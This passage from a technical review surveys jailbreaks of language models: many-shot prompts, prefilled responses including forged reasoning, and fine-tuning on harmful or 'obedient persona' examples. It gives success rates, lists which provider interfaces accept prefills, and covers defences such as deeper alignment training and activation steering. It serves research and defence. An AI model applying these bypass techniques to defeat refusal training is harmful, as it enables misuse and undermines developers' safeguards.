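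Current evidence suggests that the harmful content of the examples affects how well many-shot jailbreaking works on at least some models, and that long filler can strengthen a different jailbreak. Kim and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on filters that look for harmful examples, but they are weaker evidence that a long prompt alone is enough to break refusal.

### Training that flattens the curve

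Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting defence would have to reduce the exponent or raise the floor $K$. One of them, Nina Panickssery, later co-wrote *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which reported that fine-tuning flattened the curve. The two researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing or, where the fake assistant had been insulting users, answering politely. Others were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

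Half of the attacks used made-up role labels. A company that hosts a model can strip the real role markers from a user's text, so attackers have to invent their own, and Ackerman and Panickssery wanted the training to cover this case. They then tested the model on four sets of attacks with 28 or 48 examples each, the most that would reliably fit in the context they used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the answers were appropriate. A negative slope in the table means harmful answers still became more likely as the number of examples grew.

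| Attack | Appropriate answers before training (%) | Appropriate answers after training (%) | Slope after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 98 | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 99 | 0.010 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 96 | 0.002 |
| Insults | 4 | 100 | 0.001 |

Before training, the slope for insults was −0.013. Training removed the downward slope on three sets and reduced it on the fourth. The model could still learn an unrelated task, labelling digits as odd or even, from examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

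Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one because they included made-up labels, without which the training did not generalize beyond its own data. The range of lengths may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and, for the supervised version, tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples and tested within that range, so the flat slopes don't show what happens beyond it. On the first set of harmful questions, they projected that the remaining slope would lead to jailbreaks at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this impossible because they took the model's limit to be 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

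In Bayesian terms, a flat curve means that $P_+/P_-$ has fallen to 1, so the fake assistant's behaviour is no longer evidence about the model's own. This goes further than lowering the prior, because no number of examples can overcome it. A ratio slightly above 1 would be hard to distinguish from 1 in a test with 48 examples, but would not give the same protection. At a ratio of 1.01, about 1,400 examples would multiply the odds by a million. At 125 tokens each, they would take up 175,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the prompt length that Claude Fable 5 accepts.

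## Prefilled responses

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the answer, and the language model continues from there. The attacker doesn't need the long run of examples that a many-shot prompt uses to make an agreeable answer likely. The prompt contains only the harmful request, plainly worded. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill, and 3 when the answer started with a short agreeable opening.

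### Why a prefill cannot disguise the request

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a prefill can't change any hidden state in the prompt. Suppose the prompt, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, fills positions 1 to 50, and the prefill fills positions 51 to 54. In the first layer, nothing at positions 1 to 50 depends on positions 51 to 54, so the layer produces the same 50 hidden states with or without the prefill. The second layer starts from those same 50 states, so its output at these positions is also unchanged, and the same holds for every later layer.

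Prefilling the response doesn't change anything the model computes from the request alone, so the attack can't work by making a harmful request look harmless. Even the model's probabilities for the first response token are the same, with refusal as likely as it would be without the prefill, but the attacker supplies that token instead of sampling it.

Like a prefill, a suffix comes after the request, so it doesn't alter the hidden states over the request. But it does alter the states at the template tokens just before the response, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes have most of their effect there. A prefill comes after those tokens, so it can't alter their states. The failure has to occur at the response positions, either in the hidden states of the inserted words or in the information that later tokens get from those words and from the prompt.

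Prefilling therefore fails the requirement that a jailbreak change the text of the request. It does better on the other three requirements, since the model stays fixed, the request keeps its content, and a stock opening depends on neither the request nor the weights. If the opening counts as style, it is the style of the response. The content-style model's best test is to restate the request in plain words, which doesn't help here because the request is already in plain words.

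### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi and colleagues explain prefilling by what they call shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the response. To measure this, they took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared how a chat model and its pretrained version predicted each token of those answers. Their measure was the KL divergence at position $k$:

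$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the chat model begins a refusal with probability 0.98 and the pretrained model with probability 0.3, and we treat all other openings as a single outcome, $D_1$ is about 1.09. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. Many tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as it would have without safety training.

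Prefilling can also make a model without safety training look safe. When Qi and colleagues started pretrained models' responses with a five-word apology and refusal, Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma-7B's from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned from ordinary text that a passage that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers just by making a refusal opening likely.

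Here is an example with invented probabilities. A model refuses at the first token with probability 0.98. If it starts agreeably instead, it turns back and refuses with probability 0.03. Without an attack, the total probability of refusal is

$$0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.03 = 0.9806$$

With a prefilled agreeable start, only the second probability matters, so the chance of refusal falls to 0.03. Suppose further training raises the chance of turning back from 0.03 to 0.90. The refusal rate on plain requests then rises from 98.06% to 99.8%, which is easy to miss, while the rate with prefills rises from 3% to 90%.

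A formula in *One Word at a Time* (2026) gives the general case. For a prompt $x$ and a prefill $p$,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x, p) = \frac{\sum_{y \text{ harmful}} P(p \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y} P(p \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)}$$

where $P(p \mid x, y)$ measures how compatible the prefill is with the response $y$. In the example, suppose that every agreeable start uses the attacker's words. Harmful responses that start this way have a total probability of $0.02 \times 0.97 = 0.0194$, and safe ones have 0.0006. The prefill discards all other responses, so the harmful share becomes $0.0194 / 0.02 = 0.97$. A prefill raises the chance of harm whenever it is more compatible with the model's harmful responses than with its safe ones, on average. This is true of any model that generates text one token at a time, whatever it has learned about the wording of requests.

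To defend against prefilling, Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 training examples in which a refusal follows a harmful request. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary instructions. The success rate of prefilling fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The model's score on a test of open-ended instructions fell by 2.3 points, and its scores on five other general tests hardly changed.

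The prefills in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training, so the result doesn't show what a longer or stranger opening would do. The same training also helped against GCG suffixes, which are designed to produce an agreeable opening. In one collection, the share of requests on which these suffixes succeeded fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The remaining successes are further evidence that suffixes do more than produce an opening. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

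Later training methods also try to affect tokens beyond the start of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed the tokens at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The staged method also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

### Where refusal fails inside the model

Shallow alignment describes a model's behaviour. Kwon, an independent researcher, looked for the mechanism in four small chat models and then checked the attack on two larger ones:

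| Model | Parameters (billions) | Refusals without a prefill (%) | Refusals with a prefill (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 100 | 3 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 63 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 98 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 98 | 24 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 | 100 | 15 |

Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could misclassify an evasive answer as compliance. But in a separate check of 50 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 45 of the 48 non-refusals contained coherent harmful material.

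A probe at the last prompt token scored requests for harmfulness from 0 to 1. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered under attack, 0.966 for those it refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The high scores under attack mean that the model complied even though it had represented the requests as harmful. The similarity of the scores with and without the attack isn't a finding, because, as Kwon points out, the attack couldn't have changed them. The probe depends a good deal on phrasing, though. It averaged 0.97 on harmful requests like those in its training data but only 0.49 on a collection phrased differently.

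In another of Kwon's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request in a sample of 240, half of which contained alarming words. SmolLM2, which refuses less overall, refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. Alarming words mattered more for harmless requests. Qwen refused 59% of harmless requests that contained them and 8% of ordinary ones, although these came from different collections. Vocabulary is only one kind of style, but in this test the refusals mainly followed content, and prefilling still removed nearly all of them.

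The strength of the harm signal did matter when the opening was weaker. After a noncommittal opening that Kwon found, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. With the full-strength opening, the model answered almost every request regardless of its score.

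### Putting the harm signal back

Kwon then intervened on the hidden states during the response, adding the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the main test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusals of harmful requests to 48%. Random directions of the same size raised them to 14% on average, though in one case to 60%. To find out where the signal was needed, Kwon took a window made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens, and added the direction to different parts of it:

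| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Whole window | 41 |
| First half | 42 |
| Second half, at double strength | 6 |
| First position only | 9 |

The first half covers the prefill and only about seven generated tokens. When Kwon left out the prefill tokens and added the direction only to the generated ones, refusals rose to at most 3%. The intervention therefore works mainly by changing the hidden states of the prefill tokens, which later tokens attend to. The intervention worked best on a very short opening (86% refusals) and worst on a long one that promised detailed instructions (6% to 12%).

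In a stronger intervention, Kwon averaged the model's hidden states early in ordinary refusals, subtracted the same average for attacked responses and added the difference during new attacks. Refusals rose from about 0% to 74% on requests that Kwon had not used to compute the difference, while random vectors of the same size had no effect. Refusals of harmless requests with the same prefill rose only from 12% to 18%, which suggests that the intervention does not simply force refusal words into any response.

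Adding a signal can restore refusal, but that doesn't show how the prefill removes it. To test this, Kwon blocked attention from the first nine generated tokens to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of responses with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens, the figures were 1% and 50%. Blocking attention to the prefill only from later tokens made almost no difference. The intervention couldn't change the first generated token, because the model predicts it at the prefill's last position. This may be one reason most of the attacks still avoided refusal.

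In the most informative control, Kwon blocked attention to the prefill in a pretrained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked other attention instead. The drop should have been small if the prefill worked by switching off a safety mechanism, since this model had none. Blocking attention to the prefill in a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mostly through ordinary continuation of text. Safety training affects what happens once the prefill's influence is gone. The chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the pretrained model did.

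The model's dependence on the opening was already there after pretraining. This is a problem for a content-style explanation of prefilling, which attributes the jailbreak to an association between style and harmlessness that the model learned in safety training. An agreeable tone also wasn't enough to produce harmful instructions, because the model continued with whatever the opening promised. When Kwon forced an equally agreeable opening that promised a poem, none of the responses contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the attack.

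Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models, neither larger than 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention still reduced harmful content but did not clearly bring refusals back. Kwon thinks whether refusals return depends on the model, and did not test frontier models.

### Does the opening erase the harm signal?

In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a linear probe to distinguish 100 harmful from 100 harmless requests using Llama-2-7B-Chat's final-layer hidden states at the end of each request, where it was over 98% accurate. When they forced an agreeable opening and applied the same probe at the following tokens, its accuracy fell rapidly to near chance (50%) and stayed only slightly above that as the model continued. They call this semantic representation decay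 and argue that the style of the opening overwrites the model's representation of intent.

The measurements are compatible because they come from different token positions. Kwon's probe reads the last prompt token, which a prefill can't affect, while Zhou and colleagues read the tokens of the opening and those after it. The model as a whole still has the information, since the hidden states over the prompt are intact and every later token can attend to them. At most, the information is missing from the final layer at the later positions.

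Even that doesn't follow from the fall in accuracy. A probe is fitted to the position it was trained on, and hidden states at another position can differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose the probe gives harmful requests a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, and classifies anything above 0 as harmful. If the forced opening lowers every score by 5, harmful requests score −3 and harmless ones −7. The probe now labels everything harmless and is right half the time, although a threshold of −5 would still separate the two groups perfectly. Such shifts are especially likely in the final layer, because its hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token and all the requests now share the same opening.

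Kwon's results show that a harm probe's reading can depend on the words at the position where it is taken. Along the probe's direction, the average for harmful requests was 2.80 when a normal response began and 0.22 with the attack's opening. That drop looks like decay, but an opening that merely announced a fun fact lowered the average further, to −0.82. Kwon declined to treat the reading as a measure of refusal or harm.

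A uniform shift of this kind doesn't explain everything Zhou and colleagues found. When they plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the harmful and harmless groups merged, whereas a uniform shift would have moved both groups and kept them apart. Some of the difference between the groups may actually shrink, although a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in the thousands of other dimensions.

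*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) dealt with the shift by measuring refusal and harmfulness separately at each token of a response and comparing the values with those for harmless responses. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By the end of the prefill, refusal had fallen to its level in harmless responses, but harmfulness stayed above its own and remained detectable afterwards.

Two other studies recovered a harm signal by probing at different tokens or training a different probe. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn deep inside a harmful response. The signal was clear at those markers and much weaker at ordinary generated tokens. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained its probe on the first few tokens generated after a prefill, and found that the probe used different directions from the one that controls refusal.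 Signals measured this late may partly reflect harmful text already in the response. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second probe on inputs that included agreeable openings, which suggests that the hidden states still held a detectable signal.

Most of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from using the first probe outside its training conditions. To check this, one could put the same opening after harmful and harmless requests, train a new probe at each position, and test it on held-out requests before any harmful text appears. If the new probes also failed, the information really would be missing at those positions.

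### Prefilling newer models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the largest study of prefilling, covered 50 open models. The researchers wrote 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, and tried them on 179 harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction. For five of six recent large models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on at least 74% of requests. With all 115 openings available, success approached 100% for nearly all the models. The exception in both tests was Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reached 75% in the second. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

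A request counts as a success here if any of the 115 attempts works, so some models would fail without a prefill. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of them at least once. A metric from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) allows for this by subtracting the compliance that occurs anyway:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \text{prefill}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

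The same subtraction credits prefilling with at most 17 points for DeepSeek-R1, but with far more for the models that mostly refused.

Generic agreement no longer works very well. It succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six models, compared with 47.1% for openings that named the topic and 73.7% for the most successful kind of opening. Developers may have trained newer models against the familiar phrases. The advantage of naming the topic fits Kwon's account, since a specific opening leaves fewer natural ways to continue. Automated judges scored all these responses, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

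Reasoning models have another chance to refuse when they write the final answer. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning stage, several models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successes because the harmful material was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, was more resistant, and the attack succeeded on 25% of requests. But when the attack skipped the model's reasoning and prefilled the final answer, it succeeded on at least 99%. This version of the attack also lowered the model's mathematics scores by 10 to 54 points for almost every kind of opening.

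Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, attacked three models through their developers' own interfaces, using 100 harmful requests. Without an attack, the models answered one request between them. With a prefill, the success rates were:

| Model | Stock opening (%) | Opening that names the topic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 56 |
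| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1 |

They also inserted forged reasoning that contained a plan to comply. By itself, this had almost no effect on any model, but combined with an opening it raised success to as much as 99%. If inserted text mattered only because models continue it, the plan should have had some effect by itself. Shallow alignment could explain why it didn't. After the forged reasoning, the model still chooses the first token of its answer, where safety training has made refusal very likely.

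Claude Haiku 4.5's result suggests that developers can train a model to resist prefilling, but a test through an interface can't rule out that a separate filter helped. Brůna and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' finding that recent Claude models have begun to detect altered message histories, though not reliably.

### Restoring refusal, or refusing the prefill

*J-Anchor*, from November 2026, describes a defence that needs no retraining. It relies on the fact that a prefill can't alter what comes before it. The defence reads the model's refusal and harmfulness signals at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then sets a target for the refusal signal during the response:

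$$z^{\star} = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\, z_{\text{harm}})$$

The scores $z$ are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. If the refusal score starts at 2, the harm score starts at 3 and $\rho$ is 2, the target is 6. If the refusal score has dropped to 1 partway through the prefill, the defence adds the missing 5 along the refusal direction. It does not intervene if both scores are low at the start. Yang and colleagues call this restoration, but with a $\rho$ of 2 or 3 the target is well above the original level.

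They tested the defence on four models with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and compared the defence with the same kind of correction along random directions. The last column shows results for 500-token prefills, which succeeded on over 90% of requests to each undefended model.

| Model | Short prefill, no defence (%) | Random directions (%) | J-Anchor (%) | J-Anchor, long prefill (%) |
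| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 | 45.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 34.5 | 3.8 | 11.5 |

On three of the models, the direction of the correction clearly matters. On Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well, so the defence may work there just by disrupting the continuation. Kwon saw something similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the response with one from a harmless request brought refusals back to 100%. Over-refusal increased only slightly, with refusals on two collections of harmless requests that sound harmful rising by between 0 and 5.3 points for the three models in the main results.

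Other defences also reassess safety after the response has begun. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) has the model reassess both the request and its own answer as it generates, which adds less than 20% to computation. *INSEP* (2026) trains the model to refuse despite openings drawn at random from a pool of 86, and tests it on openings outside the pool. The variety in training should keep the model from learning to resist only a few stock phrases.

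A company that serves a model can also stop callers from writing the start of a response. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to developers. The software company Agno says in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude models from version 4.6 onward don't accept prefills. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefills written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can return an error with Haiku 5.5, released in October.

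When Brůna and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's interfaces ignored any response text that the caller supplied. Google's main interface for Gemini 3 no longer accepted prefills, but its OpenAI-compatible interface still did. DeepSeek let callers write both the opening of the response and the model's reasoning.

People who run an open model themselves face none of these restrictions and can also leave out a defence like J-Anchor, so the only protection is whatever the developer trained into the weights.

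## Fine-tuning attacks

People who can run an open model can also train it further, and further training can undo the protection in its weights. Some companies offer a similar service for closed models, in which customers upload examples and the company trains a private copy on them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents, and the model then gave seriously harmful answers to 88.8% of harmful requests, up from 1.8%. (Qi later led the work on shallow safety alignment.)

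### Harmful, obedient and harmless examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on three kinds of training data. They tested every model on 330 harmful instructions, none of which appeared in the training data, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

| Training data | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 |
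| 10 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 examples of an obedient identity | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0 | 87.3 |
| 10 examples of an obedient identity | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 |

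In the identity examples, which contained nothing harmful, the assistant adopted a new persona devoted to obedience and carried out innocent instructions. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The figures are the highest across several lengths of training. The test prompts also invoked the new persona, both before and after training. The original models refused under the same prompts, so the training caused the change, but the test doesn't show how often the trained models would answer a request without the persona.

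Alpaca is an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers that a business might use with no bad intentions. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, also weakened refusal in both models. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it.

Adding examples of refusal to the fine-tuning data reduced harmful responses, but unevenly. When 100 were added to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 to the Alpaca dataset reduced the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

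### The same prompt, a different model

The content-style graph has a node for the right response, Y, but none for the response that the model actually gives. Call that response R. It depends on the prompt and the weights:

X → R ← θ

Rewording a request is an intervention on X. Fine-tuning is the intervention do(θ = θ′), and its effect on refusal is

$$P(R = \text{refuse} \mid x,\, do(\theta = \theta')) - P(R = \text{refuse} \mid x,\, do(\theta = \theta_0))$$

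where $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $x$ is the same in both terms. Qi and colleagues measured almost exactly this, because they gave the original and fine-tuned models the same requests with the same system prompt. The attack leaves the request's text alone, and it violates the requirement that the model stay fixed. Attackers who reword a request look for an input that the model's rule handles badly, whereas fine-tuning replaces the rule.

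In the scoring example, the original model refused when $c + 3s - 2 > 0$. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the weight on $c$ from 1 to 0.2 and the weight on $s$ from 3 to 0.6, but leaves the threshold at 2.

| Request | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, familiar wording | +2 | −1.2 |
| Harmful, reworded | −1 | −1.8 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | +1 | −1.4 |
| Harmless, ordinary wording | −2 | −2 |

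The harmful request now scores −1.2 even in its most recognizable wording, so no rewording restores refusal. This contradicts the content-style model's prediction that restating a disguised request in plain words restores refusal.

A much smaller repair would work, though. Because both weights are a fifth of what they were, lowering the threshold to 0.4 would restore all four original decisions. Another model might stop refusing because its threshold rose, and a third because it could no longer infer $c$ from the text. All three would answer the same harmful requests, so we could not tell from their answers alone which change had occurred.

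### When harmless examples do the most damage

Harmless datasets differ widely in how much they weaken refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the effect depends on whether the training makes a model answer requests it would have refused. Training a model to answer harmless requests that sound alarming replaces a refusal with an answer, as training on harmful examples does.

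The original scoring rule gives a harmless request in alarming wording a score of +1. For the model to answer it, training has to bring that score below zero, either by lowering the weight on $s$ or by raising the threshold. If the weight falls from 3 to 1.5, the harmless request scores −0.5 and the model answers it, while a harmful request in the same wording scores +0.5 and is still refused. If the threshold rises from 2 to 4.5, the harmless request scores −1.5 and the harmful one −0.5, so the model answers both. Both changes fit the harmless training examples equally well.

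Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmless examples that it had initially refused at similar rates, 94% and 91%. In one set, the model could learn to ignore a predictable surface feature, and after training it complied with 5% of harmful requests. It could not do this with the other set, and after training it complied with 69%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the researchers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, but the gap is very large.

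To reduce over-refusal, Liu and colleagues also trained models to answer harmless questions containing alarming words. Their training data included refusals of harmful requests, which would have penalized a model for refusing all requests less often. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a dependence on wording explains why the model initially refused the harmless examples, but not why it later answered plainly worded harmful requests.

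### Why unrelated training reaches refusal

There is a respectable argument that training on, say, math problems should leave refusal almost untouched. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, set it out before rejecting it. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss of aligned behaviour is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

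where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. A few directions account for most of this sensitivity. Suppose refusal depends on 100 directions in a model with 8 billion weights. A random change would put, on average, one part in 80 million of its squared length into those 100 directions, so it would do almost no damage.

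Yet harmless training often damages refusal within a few steps, and some tasks do much more damage than others. Springer and colleagues say the argument wrongly assumes that training moves the weights in a random direction and that this direction stays fixed. If the first step points partly along a sensitive direction, refusal starts to weaken immediately. Their theory mainly concerns the less obvious case, in which the first step avoids the sensitive directions.

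A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, illustrates the idea. Both start at 0, refusal depends only on $v$, and fine-tuning reduces the loss $-u - uv$. At the start, changing $v$ doesn't affect the loss because $v$ is multiplied by $u$, which is zero, so training raises only $u$. Once $u$ is positive, raising $v$ also reduces the loss. After a short training time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $v$ is about $t^2/2$. The damage to refusal is proportional to $v^2$, so it grows as $t^4$, and training for twice as long does roughly sixteen times the damage.

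Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call the bending towards sensitive directions "curvature coupling". Where it exists, they show that damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. A defence that removes the sensitive part of the first update would therefore protect the model only briefly.

The theorem doesn't establish that real models have this coupling, and Springer and colleagues did not measure it because doing so takes too much computation. A fourth-power curve also starts very flat, so when refusal collapses within five steps, as in one result they cite, immediate overlap with the sensitive directions seems a more natural explanation.

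To test for overlap, they trained two small models on seven datasets and scored how far the overall weight change from each run lay along the directions that matter for safe answers. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that did serious damage from those that did little. It did not clearly separate them with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights. The full fine-tuning results show that damaging training moves the weights in sensitive directions, but not that curvature causes this movement.

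Springer and colleagues also call the damage unavoidable, a stronger claim than their results support. After LoRA training on 100 math problems, Llama-3.2-3B's average harmfulness was 1.10 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 1.11 before.

### A broken path to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, agree that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions but locate the failure in the last layers. On their account, fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize a harmful request but damages the path from recognition to refusal.

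Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until its attack success rate was 0%, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The rate rose to 85.7%. An older explanation is that such collapses come from a few unusual examples that push the weights against safety. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with safety usually reduced the damage, but attack success rates were still 53% to 71%, depending on the selection method and the model's earlier safety training.

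Guo and colleagues then measured how sensitive the model's refusals were to changes in each block of weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 after fine-tuning, while the corresponding figure for answers to science questions rose by only 1.2. To follow refusal through the model, they converted the hidden state after each layer $\ell$ into token scores, as if it were the last layer, and computed a margin:

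$$m_\ell = \max_{\text{refusal tokens}} z_\ell - \max_{\text{compliance tokens}} z_\ell$$

The margin is the best refusal token's score minus the best compliance token's score, so scores of 12 and 9 give a margin of +3 in favor of refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. The rise in the refusal score is good evidence that some of the refusal signal survives fine-tuning.

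In a more striking result, Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin by copying its hidden state after the final layer, at the position where the response begins, into the fine-tuned model. This result is weaker than it looks, because after the final layer a model only has to turn the hidden state into token probabilities, so the copied state already contains the safe model's choice of word. The patch would have worked about as well if the damage had occurred in the first layer. Patches at earlier layers are more informative, and they had less effect. That is consistent with changes in the later layers, but it may also be because each patch restored the original state at only one position and left the altered states at all the others.

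The damage was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Without further training, starting the response with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's safety knowledge is intact. However, Qi's later study found that a refusal opening also makes pretrained models look safe, even though they have had no safety training.

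In the same Llama run, the score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 66.5% to 52.5%. Qwen2.5-7B is a cleaner example of refusal loss, since its score fell only from 74.0% to 70.9% while attack success rose from 0% to 72.4%.

### Moved directions and missing words

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, conclude that fine-tuning moves the structure behind refusal rather than just leaving it unused. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and tracked a few refusal directions. They measured how strongly harmful requests activated the original directions, then re-estimated the directions in the fine-tuned model to see how far they had turned. For a single direction that turns through an angle $\varphi$, their measure of drift is $1 - |\cos\varphi|$, so a turn of 60 degrees gives 0.5. As training went on, activation along the original directions fell, while drift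 and attack success rose.

This seems to contradict the routing account, but both could be right. If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, fine-tuning could move the refusal directions without changing how models recognize harm. The two studies also used different training data, with ten harmful examples in one and a hundred harmless ones in the other.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's defence is stronger evidence that drift weakens refusal than these correlations are, because it intervenes on the drift. It freezes the model's weights, learns edits to the hidden states, and penalizes edits along the original refusal directions. Attacks succeeded about as often as they did on the original models, and the models still learned their new tasks.

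Other researchers looked for the damage in the model's choice of words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with those of its pretrained version over safe responses to harmful questions. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Then they changed the scores of these tokens while the model was generating responses, and did the same with 50 random tokens:

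| Intervention | Attack success, safety tokens (%) | Attack success, random tokens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Raise their scores | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Block them completely | 41.5 | 34.0 |

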